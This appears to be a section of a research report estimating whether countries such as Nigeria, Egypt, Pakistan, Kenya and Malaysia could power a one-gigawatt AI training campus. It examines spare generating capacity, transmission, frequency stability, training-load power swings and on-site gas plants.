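The power stations on Nigeria's grid have a combined rating of roughly 13,000 MW, but on a typical day in 2025 only about 4,000 to 5,500 MW reached customers. Some units are broken, others have no gas because the power sector owes its suppliers money, and the transmission network can't carry everything the working plants could produce. Assuming 35% of the rated capacity is available, Nigeria has about 4,600 MW of firm capacity.

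Subtracting the recorded peak also gives the wrong answer where the grid can't meet demand. Nigeria's record, about 5,800 MW in March 2025, is the most its grid has ever delivered. The country's more than 200 million people would use more if they could get it, since millions of homes and businesses run their own generators. Nigeria's spare firm capacity is therefore well below zero, although subtracting the recorded peak from installed capacity would suggest room for seven campuses.

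Egypt has enough working plants but not always enough fuel. It has close to 60,000 MW installed, much of it modern gas plant, and its peak demand in the summer of 2025 was just under 40,000 MW. Installed capacity exceeds that peak plus a 15% reserve by around 14,000 MW. But Egypt's gas output had been falling since 2021, and in the summers of 2023 and 2024 the government imposed rolling blackouts because it didn't have enough fuel for its plants.

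Part of the cause was unpaid bills to foreign producers. Egypt Oil & Gas' *EOG Newspaper June 2026 Issue* (2026) reports that the petroleum minister said the arrears had slowed drilling and held back oil and gas output. The debt had fallen to $1.3 billion by December 2025 and to zero by June 2026.

Clearing the debt should bring drilling back, but new wells take years to make up for a long decline. The reference load would burn about 0.14 billion cubic feet of gas a day in an efficient plant. At that rate, the 330 billion cubic feet that the oil company Agiba announced it had discovered this year would last six or seven years if all of it were recoverable. So Egypt could realistically find or import enough gas for one campus. For Egypt, the formula must also account for whether each plant has a fuel contract through the summer.

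Pakistan has more generating capacity than its customers can afford to use. It has around 46,000 MW installed against a summer peak of about 30,000 MW, and winter demand is far lower. The state promised to pay many of the newer plants whether or not they ran, and it recovers the cost through electricity bills. High bills drove homes and factories to buy solar panels, which left fewer customers to share the fixed payments. Several of the plants also burn imported gas or coal, which Pakistan must buy in dollars. In May 2025 the government set aside 2,000 MW for bitcoin mining and AI data centers, hoping to sell some of the surplus.

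An AI developer might see this differently from a Pakistani household. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the reference load would cost about $900 million a year, while the chips to fill the campus would cost tens of billions. The developer's payments for power would also cover the fuel, whose cost keeps the idle plants idle. Pakistan's dams produce much less in winter and some of its plants are old, so not all of the 16,000 MW gap is spare. But after a 15% reserve the gap would still be more than 11,000 MW, and only about a tenth of that would have to be available to supply the campus. Of the four countries, Pakistan looks the most likely to have a gigawatt of spare firm capacity already built.

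### Making room without new plants

A government that wants a campus quickly can take power from an existing user. That user must draw a lot of power day and night and be close enough to the site to share its transmission lines. Aluminum smelters fit best, and countries with cheap northern hydropower have several. Bitcoin mines are even easier to remove, because they employ few people and no other industry depends on their output.

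Kenya could not free a gigawatt even by closing all its industrial and large commercial customers. Together they used about 660 MW on average in the second half of 2025, and adding the power lost on the lines that serve them does not bring the total to a gigawatt.

Kenya could free some power by reducing grid losses. Kenya Power loses about 23% of its electricity between the plants and the paying customers, while its regulator allows 17.5%. The gap averages about 100 MW, but closing it would free less than that because part of the loss is theft, and people who steal electricity still use it.

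A grid can also make room for a campus that uses less power in the hours when supply is short. In 2025 a team at Duke University led by Tyler Norris estimated how much new load the 22 largest US grid areas could take on those terms without new power plants. They could add 76,000 MW if the new users gave up 0.25% of their annual energy at peak times, 98,000 MW at 0.5%, and 126,000 MW at 1%. These estimates cover only generation, not whether the transmission lines could carry the power.

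For the reference load, 0.25% of a year's energy equals 22 hours at full power. Training can tolerate that because developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, and can resume from them later. The chips in a large run work in step, so it isn't practical to switch off a random tenth of them. Operators can instead lower the power limit on all of them, which slows the run by a smaller percentage than it cuts power. Less urgent experiments are the easiest work to postpone. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours during a peak in demand. A gigawatt campus would be thousands of times larger, but pausing jobs would still be possible.

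Long cuts would slow training substantially. A campus that shut down from 5 to 10 pm every day would lose 21% of its computing time, so a 90-day training run would take 114 days. That would be a serious handicap for a company racing competitors, but a haven developer with no better site might accept it.

Flexibility works in the United States because its grids have idle capacity for most of the year. In the Duke data, average demand was about 53% of the peak. Kenya's average demand is about 1,790 MW, or 70% of its record peak, so its grid has much less idle capacity. Adding 1,000 MW would raise the average to 2,790 MW, which is more than the country's firm capacity even if demand never rose above the average.

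Kenya does have some spare geothermal steam, which it vents at night for lack of customers. If its geothermal plants had run at full effective capacity all year, they would have produced about 1.25 TWh more than they did, an average of 143 MW. That figure is an upper limit on the spare power because some of the gap comes from repairs, and the gap is shrinking as night-time demand grows. It might be enough for something like the original first phase, if the site paused every evening. In December the utility was still reporting a large evening shortfall alongside daytime surpluses from wind and solar (Kamau, *Kenya Power seeks new electricity producers to avert blackouts*).

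### A quick screen by share of supply

Dividing the reference load by a country's total supply is a useful first step before collecting all the numbers in the formula. In this table, supply means generation plus net imports. Kenya's figures come from the sources above, and the others are round numbers for 2024 and 2025.

| Country | Annual supply (TWh) | Reference load as share of supply | Peak demand (MW) | Reference load as share of peak |
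|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,000 | 0.9% | 160,000 | 0.6% |
| France | 450 | 1.9% | 87,000 | 1.1% |
| United Kingdom | 320 | 2.7% | 47,000 | 2.1% |
| Egypt | 230 | 3.8% | 40,000 | 2.5% |
| Pakistan | 130 | 6.7% | 30,000 | 3.3% |
| Nigeria | 38 | 23% | 5,800 | 17% |
| Kenya | 15.7 | 56% | 2,549 | 39% |

Below about 3%, a country could absorb the campus as it absorbs a few years of ordinary growth or a new industrial district, and connecting the site is more likely to cause delay than the size of the load. Of the three rich countries, France is in the strongest position, because its nuclear plants have energy to spare for most of the year and a campus could pause on the few coldest evenings. The load would be the smallest share in Japan, although Japan imports nearly all its fuel. Britain already imports about a tenth of its power.

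Above about 20%, a country would have to build most of the campus's power supply specially for it. Kenya's peak demand rose by 151 MW in the year to December 2025, so one campus would equal more than six years of growth at that pace. Between those levels, the share alone is not enough to judge whether a country can spare the power. Egypt and Pakistan look similar in the table, but Egypt's spare power depends on gas deliveries in July and August, and Pakistan's depends on which of its idle plants can still start.

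## Whether the grid can carry and withstand the load

### Getting a gigawatt to one site

A country with a gigawatt of spare firm capacity still has to deliver it to one place. Grids do this at high voltage because the same power then requires less current. The reference load would draw about 1,440 amperes through each conductor at 400 kilovolts (kV) and about 4,370 at 132 kV. Over a short distance, one modern 400 kV circuit, a set of three conductors, can carry 1,000 MW, while carrying it at 132 kV would take six to ten circuits. Over several hundred kilometers, voltage becomes hard to control, and the practical limit of an ordinary 400 kV circuit falls toward 600 MW.

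Planners also build grids to survive the loss of any one part, a rule engineers call N-1. For the reference load, that means at least two 400 kV circuits, each able to carry the campus's full load and preferably on separate rows of towers. At the site, a substation connects the lines to large transformers that lower the voltage. Four transformers rated at 400 megavolt-amperes each (MVA, an equipment rating unit close to a megawatt) would be enough, since any three could carry the load while crews repaired the fourth.

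| Equipment | What the reference load needs | Rough wait in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | four of about 400 MVA | 2 to 4 years from order |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | a dozen or more | 2 to 3 years |
| 400 kV substation | one, sometimes two | 2 to 4 years, including equipment |
| 400 kV line | two circuits from a strong point on the grid | 2 to 4 years where the state can get land quickly, often 5 to 10 in Europe and North America |

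The IEA found in early 2025 that waits for transformers and cables had almost doubled since 2021. The work can overlap, so a developer starting from nothing can expect to wait about three years for a connection. To meet the two-year limit for "feasible now", the site would need to be next to an existing substation with spare capacity, or the developer would have to buy transformers that someone else had already ordered. Closed smelters and coal plants are attractive because they already have lines and transformers.

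In the United States and Europe, developers also wait in line behind other applicants. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reviews connection policy in 17 markets and concludes that most measures meant to speed up connections are too new to judge. The measure with the best evidence is requiring applicants to put money at risk. When Ohio Power introduced a tariff that did this, its pipeline of requested load fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, presumably because many of the requests were speculative. PJM has proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). A haven government with one favored campus could move it to the front of the line, but the campus would still have to wait for transformers.

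### Johor's connection limits

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, became the region's data center hub after Singapore paused new projects between 2019 and 2022. Its data center capacity has reached about 3.8 GW, almost one and a half times the state's electricity demand, according to EdgeProp. These figures imply that Johor's demand is about 2.6 GW, so most of the data center capacity can't be drawing power yet. The reference load would add nearly 40% to the state's demand.

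Johor has about 6.8 GW of power plants, mostly gas and coal (NewPages' *Johor’s Data Centre Expansion Could Consume 40% of State Electricity by 2035*), and it shares a grid with the rest of Peninsular Malaysia, where demand peaks at about 21 GW. *Johor Data Centre Boom Faces Power Grid Bottlenecks Despite Strong Investment* (2026) reports that Malaysia has enough plants and that delays in grid connections and approvals now decide whether projects finish on time. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects pressure on Johor's supply to ease from 2031, when new solar farms with batteries should be running, but thinks the state will also need more grid investment.

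The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, has responded with a fast lane for data centers that has cut connection times from 36 months to as little as 12, according to The Star's *TNB’s RM43bil grid modernisation gears up for rapid growth* (2026). Twelve months is shorter than the usual wait for a large transformer, so the fast lane probably depends on existing substations and equipment already on order. Projects may also win approval faster than the utility can reinforce the lines that feed them. Johor now asks each new project to explain where its electricity will come from, and a state committee checks the proposal against local utility limits (btw.media).

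None of these projects is close to a gigawatt. By early 2026 Tenaga Nasional supplied 36 data centers with a planned capacity of about 4.5 GW, an average of 125 MW each, and another 23 with 3.8 GW, an average of 165 MW each, were under construction (Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026*). A large Johor campus signed for 280 MW in January, less than a third of the reference load (The Star's *TM Nxera partners with TNB to secure 280MW for data centre campus* (2026)). Malaysia could probably connect a gigawatt at one site, but more likely in stages over several years than in the 12 months it can offer a smaller customer.

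### The largest single contingency

The grid has to stay stable if a running campus suddenly disconnects. Operators hold enough reserve to cover the largest single contingency, which is the biggest sudden loss of one plant, line or load that the system must withstand. On a small grid, a gigawatt campus would become that contingency.

Losing a load is dangerous because the power plants keep producing for it. Most generators are heavy machines that spin in step with the grid, at 50 cycles per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in most countries and 60 in North America. When demand disappears, the surplus power speeds them up and frequency rises. When a power plant fails, they slow down and frequency falls. In the first moments, before any plant responds, the rate of change is

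*rate = f × lost power / (2 × H × online capacity)*

where *f* is grid frequency and *H*, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated output. A typical value for a grid of thermal and hydropower plants is about 4 seconds. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through electronics and normally add nothing to it.

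If a 50 Hz grid with 5,000 MVA of generators online and an inertia constant of 4 seconds lost 1,000 MW of load, its frequency would initially rise at 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 5,000) = 1.25 Hz per second. The next table repeats the calculation for other grids. Its last column shows how long frequency would take to reach 51.5 Hz if nothing responded. Many power plants disconnect at about that level to protect their turbines.

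| Generators online | Rate after losing 1,000 MW | Time to reach 51.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 MVA (about Kenya's size) | 2.1 Hz per second | 0.7 seconds |
| 5,000 MVA (about Nigeria's) | 1.25 Hz per second | 1.2 seconds |
| 12,500 MVA | 0.5 Hz per second | 3 seconds |
| 20,000 MVA | 0.31 Hz per second | 5 seconds |
| 100,000 MVA | 0.06 Hz per second | 24 seconds |

Ireland and mainland Australia limit the rate of frequency change to 1 Hz per second, measured over half a second, and Great Britain's operator aims for 0.5. Above those rates, protection on smaller generators can respond as if there were a local fault and switch them off. Turbine controls need several seconds to cut output, so on the two smallest grids they would act too late. Some plants would disconnect, supply might then fall below demand, and a national blackout would be likely.

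### Data centers that disconnect themselves

Redundant lines don't prevent a sudden loss of load. Data centers have batteries and diesel generators, and their protection equipment switches to them when it detects a fault on the grid. A short circuit lowers the voltage across a whole region for a few hundredths of a second, so hundreds of buildings can disconnect from the grid at the same moment.

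On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in Virginia. Repeated attempts to reconnect the line produced six faults in 82 seconds, and each time voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Grid equipment cleared every fault correctly within 66 milliseconds, but customers' own equipment still disconnected about 1,500 MW of data centers. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Amazon engineer Shalin Savalia explains that most of the loss came at the third dip, because many sites were set to switch to backup power after three disturbances in a minute. Staff then had to reconnect the sites by hand, which took hours.

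PJM recorded a similar loss of about 1,500 MW in the same area on February 17, 2025. More than twice as much load dropped on July 22, 2026, after a 230 kV line failed in northern Virginia. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW left the grid, which raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW disconnected about a minute later because of the high voltage. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the overall drop at about 3,800 MW and the peak frequency at 60.092 Hz. About 3,200 MW of the surplus flowed into neighboring grids within half a minute. PJM restored its balance within nine minutes and reported no significant harm to reliability.

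PJM could absorb the loss because it belongs to a grid that covers most of eastern North America, where 3,800 MW was only about 1% of the power being generated. A 1,000 MW campus would be an equally small share of a grid generating about 100,000 MW.

Regulators have since begun to require data centers to "ride through" such faults by staying connected while voltage dips and recovers. Texas was first, with a rule that took effect on August 1, 2026. The first sites built to it are about to open, according to *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026), an opinion article by the head of a company that sells power equipment. PJM's draft rule (PJM, 2026) would give sites already in progress until November 2027 to comply, or a year after opening if that is later. PJM could require a site that was contributing to instability to comply within 90 days.

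National rules are further behind. In May, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the United States and much of Canada, issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC asked planners to identify faults that could make many data centers drop off the grid at the same time and to include those losses in their studies, but compliance was voluntary. In July the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that the first set would cover sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. It deals mainly with connection requirements and data for computer models. NERC expects to add ride-through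 requirements in 2027, and Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, reports that a NERC working group recommends using the Texas rule as the baseline.

A haven would probably have no such rules, but its grid operator could write the same requirements into a contract. The developer would have good reason to accept them, because a national blackout would also stop the training run.

### Why training makes power swing

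A training run causes a different problem even when nothing breaks, because its power draw swings sharply. The chips all compute together for a second or so, drawing close to their maximum power, then all pause to exchange results, drawing little more than they do when idle. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw drops by about 80% almost instantly. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) notes that serving users doesn't produce similar patterns.

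The size of the swing depends on how many chips share one job. If all 590,000 H100s in the reference campus worked on a single run, and each chip's power dropped 80% from 700 watts, the drop would take about 330 MW off the grid and the recovery would put it back, every few seconds or faster. The 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier needs only 37,000 H100s and would swing by about 21 MW. The swings from many smaller jobs also tend to cancel out, because their pauses fall at different times.

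In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, measured these power swings on real training jobs. Most of the swing fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. This range overlaps with frequencies at which grids naturally oscillate, for example when power moves slowly back and forth between distant regions. A load that varies at the same frequency can make the oscillation grow. Choukse and colleagues cite a Florida power plant that malfunctioned in January 2019 and drove an oscillation of about 200 MW, which is smaller than the swing a single training run would cause at the reference campus. The oscillation stopped only when the plant went out of service.

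Turbine shafts have natural frequencies, mostly from 7 cycles per second upward. Less of the power fluctuation from training jobs falls in that range, but operators still have to check for it, because sustained vibration can crack a shaft and replacing one takes a long time. Grid monitoring has already linked data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). *EasyRider* reports that authorities have refused some projects because of the instability training could cause.

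Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies:

- **Software** can give the chips dummy calculations during the pauses. Their version slowed training by less than 5%, but it tied up many ordinary processors and wasted energy. On a cluster of about 100 MW, similar software removed the training pulses completely (*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026)).
- **The chips themselves** can hold a minimum power level. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of maximum, the run used 10.5% more energy. The remaining variation was still about 20% of the chip's rated power, because chips briefly exceed their rating. A utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW would reject that.
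- **Storage in each rack** can charge during the pauses and discharge during the computing. It wastes little energy and smooths best, but costs more and can't hold enough to cover the start or end of a whole run.

They recommend combining storage with smoothing on the chips, as Nvidia's newer GB300 racks do (NVIDIA). Estimates of how long the smoothing hardware lasts differ. Choukse and colleagues expected the feature on the earlier GB200 chips to have a reasonable life compared with the usual five years for a chip, although they wanted more data from real use. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives one to two years for the features built into some newer racks, depending on use. Oracle was explaining its choice of software, but it runs large training clusters, so its estimate deserves some weight.

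The chips in the reference campus draw about 410 MW at full power, so using 10.5% more energy adds about 40 MW to the campus's average use but nothing to its peak. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs some $35 million a year. A developer spending tens of billions on chips can afford this, so power swings are a solvable problem on all but the smallest grids.

Power plants can need from one to 90 minutes to follow a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA, so a large training run has to ramp up on a schedule agreed with the grid operator. A crash is harder to manage because every chip stops at once and demand stays down. To soften the drop, the chips can keep their power draw artificially high for a short time and then reduce it gradually.

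### Protecting the grid from losing the whole campus

Smoothing doesn't help if the campus disconnects. The cheapest protection is to set its equipment to ride through ordinary faults and to remove the schemes that count disturbances. Savalia warns that some of these changes are simple adjustments, but others require design changes that take years, and some existing equipment can't be made to ride through faults. Developers of a new campus can specify suitable equipment from the start.

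A large battery on the grid side of the connection can absorb the surplus while power plants reduce their output. A half-charged battery of 1,000 MW and 1,000 MWh could absorb the campus's entire load for half an hour. At recent prices it would cost perhaps $120 million to $250 million, less than 1% of the cost of the chips. It has to connect to the grid separately from the campus, or a single broken line could disconnect both.

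Synchronous condensers, large spinning machines with no turbine attached, are another option because they add inertia and help hold voltage steady. Limiting the rise in frequency to 0.5 Hz per second after a 1,000 MW loss of load takes 50,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, and the 5,000 MVA grid in the worked example has 20,000. A condenser at Moneypoint in Ireland stores about 4,000 megawatt-seconds and cost around €50 million, so that grid would need eight of them, for roughly €400 million. Condensers only slow the rise in frequency, so something else, such as a battery, still has to absorb the surplus power.

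A developer could also split the campus into four blocks of 250 MW on separate substations, so that losing one would change the 5,000 MVA grid's frequency by only 0.31 Hz per second. The blocks would need fast fiber between them to train one model, and they would need to be far apart because a voltage dip can cover a wide area. In the July 2026 event, the failure of one line caused data centers in two Virginia counties to disconnect from the grid. Splitting a campus within a single valley would protect against a failed transformer, but much less against a short circuit on the main line.

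### The smallest grid that could take the reference load

The sudden losses that grids are already prepared to survive provide a check on the formula. The next table compares these losses with each grid's peak demand, in round figures. The Texas figure is for losing load, and the others are for losing supply.

| Grid | Planned sudden loss | Peak demand | Loss as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island of Ireland | 500 MW | 7,500 MW | 7% |
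| Great Britain | 1,800 MW | 47,000 MW | 4% |
| Texas | 2,600 MW | 85,000 MW | 3% |
| Continental Europe | 3,000 MW | 400,000 MW | under 1% |

At Great Britain's 4%, a 1,000 MW campus would need a grid with a peak of 25,000 MW. The formula gives about the same answer, because a limit of 0.5 Hz per second requires 12,500 MVA of spinning generators at the hour of lowest demand in the year, when demand is often around half the peak.

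As a rule of thumb, a grid with a peak above 25,000 MW can take the reference load with ordinary precautions. Between 10,000 and 25,000 MW, it would need ride-through equipment and a large battery, and possibly condensers. Below 10,000 MW, the campus should not connect as a single block, and the developer would be better off generating its own power. A large share of wind or solar on the grid raises these thresholds because it reduces inertia.

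Egypt passes easily on this measure, and Peninsular Malaysia falls in the middle band. Pakistan passes in summer, but its demand drops to around 10,000 MW on winter nights, so it would need the extra equipment too. Nigeria and Kenya fail.

Grid size here means the size of the whole synchronous grid, which includes all the generators that spin in step, in any country. A small country whose grid runs in step with a large neighbor's shares the neighbor's inertia, but the lines between them must have room for nearly the full 1,000 MW of surplus when the campus disconnects, as PJM's did in 2026. If those lines fail while the campus is operating, the small country's grid has to keep running on its own generators.

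## Building gas power on site to bypass the grid

A developer who can't get a gigawatt from the grid can build a power plant next to the campus. This behind-the-meter generation supplies the site without using the public network, although many sites keep a grid connection as backup or plan to add one later. A site with no connection, called an island, needs no spare national capacity and can't black out the country if it fails. On-site power could therefore in principle make a candidate such as Nigeria viable, even though its grid fails the first two tests. The developer would need to find gas, generators and spare parts instead.

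### Choosing the machines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft. The largest, called heavy-duty turbines, produce 250 MW or more each. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine, which yields 50% to 80% more electricity from the same fuel. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and industrial turbines are simpler machines of similar size. Piston engines work like car engines, and the bigger ones are over 10 meters long. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it.

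| Option | Size of one unit | Fuel use (million Btu per MWh) | Wait for a new order | Cost per kW installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined cycle with heavy-duty turbines | 250–600 MW | 6.4 | turbines in 2029–2031 | about $2,800 |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 MW | 9.3 | 18–36 months, now often longer | $1,700–2,000 |
| Industrial turbines | 5–50 MW | 10.5 | 12–36 months, now often longer | $1,500–1,800 |
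| Piston engines | 3–20 MW | 8.5 | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | 6.5 | weeks to install once delivered | $3,000–4,000 |

A British thermal unit (Btu) is a unit of heat, and 3,412 Btu equal one kilowatt-hour. The fuel figures are typical values at full output. Most of the costs and waits come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The combined-cycle cost comes from Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*, which reports that it is triple the 2021 level.

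Combined-cycle plants burn the least gas of any option that developers have built at gigawatt scale, but they take the longest. After the turbines arrive, building and testing the plant takes two years or more. Developers have cared much more about speed than about fuel efficiency. Pandey and colleagues observe that the supplier with free production slots tends to win the deal, whatever the specifications.

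Developers building gas power on site have lately favored piston engines. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that turbine makers are sold out until after 2030 because data centers compete with utilities for the same machines. Utilities buy far fewer engines. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with off-grid data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. Engines also suit poor, hot countries because they tolerate dust, impure fuel and high temperatures better than many turbines do.

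An entire off-grid power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Holbrook and colleagues, or about $4 billion for the reference load. That is a small fraction of what the chips cost.

### Spare units and batteries

An island has no neighbors to draw on when a generator breaks down, so it needs spare units, and the number depends heavily on their size. Suppose each machine is out of service 8% of the time, at random, and the developer wants enough working machines to supply 1,000 MW for 99.9% of the year. (The US grid averages 99.93%, according to Pandey and colleagues.) A little probability theory gives the size of the fleet:

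| Unit | Units that must run | Units to install | Installed capacity | Extra capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 MW piston engine | 236 | about 275 | 1,170 MW | 17% |
| 30 MW aeroderivative turbine | 34 | 44 | 1,320 MW | 32% |
| 400 MW heavy-duty turbine | 3 | 6 | 2,400 MW | 140% |

A real developer would run the large turbines steadily, cover their failures with small ones, and schedule maintenance instead of leaving it to chance, so it would not buy six large turbines to run three. Still, analysts find the same pattern. Nevokshonoff, an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, puts the required capacity at about 1.5 times the load for large turbines and 1.1 times for smaller units. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the extra capacity at 30% to 70%.

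Training needs less spare generating capacity because it tolerates interruptions. Pandey and colleagues note that this let the operators at Memphis and Abilene avoid overbuilding. A haven campus that did little except train could probably manage with 10% spare capacity if it used small generating units.

Batteries are harder to leave out, because without a grid connection a few hundred generators must absorb the power swings of a training run. If a run on all the reference campus's H100s dropped 330 MW at once, the frequency of a 1,170 MW engine fleet with an inertia constant of 1.5 seconds would start to rise at 4.7 Hz per second, more than nine times the limit Great Britain aims for. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, and xAI responded by installing 150 MW of Tesla batteries. The oilfield services company Liberty Energy told investors in July 2026 that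 battery power averages half of gas capacity at the data centers it supplies. At that ratio, the engine fleet in the table would need about 580 MW of batteries, which with an hour of storage would cost roughly $70 million to $145 million at the battery prices used earlier.

### How much gas a gigawatt burns

At 8 million Btu per MWh, a middling figure for on-site plants, the reference load needs:

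1. 1,000 MW × 24 hours = 24,000 MWh a day.
2. 24,000 × 8 million = 192 billion Btu a day.
3. A cubic foot of gas holds about 1,037 Btu, so the plant burns about 185 million cubic feet a day, which is 68 billion cubic feet or 1.9 billion cubic meters a year.

A real contract implies a similar gas requirement. The pipeline company Energy Transfer agreed to deliver 150 million cubic feet a day to a campus in Hubbard, Texas. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that this is enough for about 750 MW of engines, or about 200 million cubic feet a day for 1,000 MW.

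Over 15 years, the reference load would use about a trillion cubic feet of gas. Geologists call a gas field a giant if it holds at least roughly three times that much, so a medium-sized field could supply one campus for its whole life. TurkStream, a big pipeline that carries Russian gas under the Black Sea, can deliver 31.5 billion cubic meters a year, enough for 16 such campuses.

A country without its own gas could import liquefied natural gas (LNG). A standard carrier holds the equivalent of about 3.6 billion cubic feet of gas, so the campus would need 19 cargoes a year. A single floating import terminal can usually handle 500 million cubic feet a day or more, well above what the campus would burn.

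The cost of fuel depends on where the gas comes from. The campus would need 70 million MMBtu (million British thermal units) of gas a year. That would cost $280 million at $4 per MMBtu, a plausible American price, and $700 million at $10, an ordinary price for imported LNG. The choice of generating plant therefore matters more in an importing country. Aeroderivative turbines would use about 45% more gas than a combined-cycle plant, which would add roughly $250 million a year at $10 per MMBtu.

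Gas has to reach the site at sufficient pressure, which can require a new pipeline. Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, applied to lay its own 16-inch pipeline there. In Louisiana, a 13-mile, 36-inch pipeline that can carry a billion cubic feet a day is due to deliver its first gas 19 months after its federal application. The pipeline meant to supply Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, was due in service in August 2026 but had no approved route by then, and Holbrook and colleagues expect first gas in April or May 2027.

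Trucks can supply gas to a small site temporarily, and some suppliers deliver compressed gas that way while a pipeline is under construction. Each truckload is about 400,000 cubic feet, so the reference campus would need about 460 a day. Its developer would do better to keep a few days' supply of LNG in tanks beside the plant in case the pipeline fails.

### What developers have built so far

The approach took off in Memphis, where xAI, now part of SpaceX, wanted its Colossus 1 cluster running sooner than the utility could supply it. Mobile generators from the energy company VoltaGrid began arriving in June 2024, and the first chips had power by early September, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of 59 US projects by the data company Cleanview. xAI was quick partly because it rented existing turbines and engines.

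In July 2025, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, to power the Colossus 2 data halls just across the state line. Mississippi let the turbines run as temporary units without an air permit for up to 12 months, an exemption that opponents are now challenging in federal court. In March 2026, the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. By mid-2026, Colossus 1 and 2 together had 1,498 MW of gas turbines running, which is the best evidence that a determined developer can install about a gigawatt of gas power in about a year.

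A haven would find it hard to build on-site gas power the same way. Most mobile turbines are in the United States and already have customers, and the project's site, a former power plant, probably came with a gas connection.

Other American sites took longer. At Abilene, Crusoe finished ten turbines totaling 360 MW in January 2026, about 13 months after its first order. The clearest test yet of whether a gigawatt campus can run without a grid will be in Shackelford County, Texas, where VoltaGrid is supplying more than 500 engines for an OpenAI campus with 1.4 GW of IT power. Oracle announced the equipment deal in October 2025, and in September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues expected the first operations to begin imminently.

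Air permits can delay a US plant, as they did with Project Jupiter. Its developer planned dozens of turbines, withdrew the permit applications in April 2026 after some 7,000 public comments, and switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which emit far fewer pollutants. In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the new permit process too. A government that wanted the plant could waive its air rules, so American permitting delays are a poor guide to how long the same plant would take there.

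Most of the on-site generation that American developers have announced doesn't exist yet. Thomas counts about 90 GW, of which 2.2% was running by mid-2026, 1.2% was under construction, 36% had permits and 60% was still an announcement or an early plan. BloombergNEF appears to be counting a similar volume. It estimates that US on-site gas plants would emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if developers built all of them, which corresponds to about 93 GW running around the clock at the 0.42 tonnes per MWh implied by the fuel figure above.

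*Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), uses a shorter list of projects and puts the US pipeline for on-site gas power at 47 GW. Satellite images showed that land clearing or construction had started at about a fifth of the projects. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, equal to between a third and a little over half of the pipeline.

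That forecast may be too low. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. But Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, quotes an insurance executive who expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss their one-to-two-year timelines. Such delays would keep the total closer to the IEA's range.

BloombergNEF adds that many of the plants are meant to run only until a grid connection arrives, although their owners may find it profitable to keep them running. In a country whose grid will never have a spare gigawatt, the developer would have to treat the on-site plant as permanent from the start and plan for ten years of fuel and repairs.

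### The queue for large turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries have won about 90% of heavy-duty gas turbine orders since 2015, according to Argus Media. In *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, Jaffe (2026) puts their backlogs at 116, 69 and 35 GW, a total of 220 GW.

| Maker | Order book, mid-2026 | Yearly output | Delivery for new orders |
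|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW of firm orders, 63 GW of reserved slots | 20 GW, rising to 30 GW in 2030 | 2031 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of firm orders | about 20 GW, rising above 30 GW by 2028–30 | at least three years; 2029 and 2030 filling up |
| Mitsubishi | 35 GW of large turbines | planned rise of about 30% | about five years |

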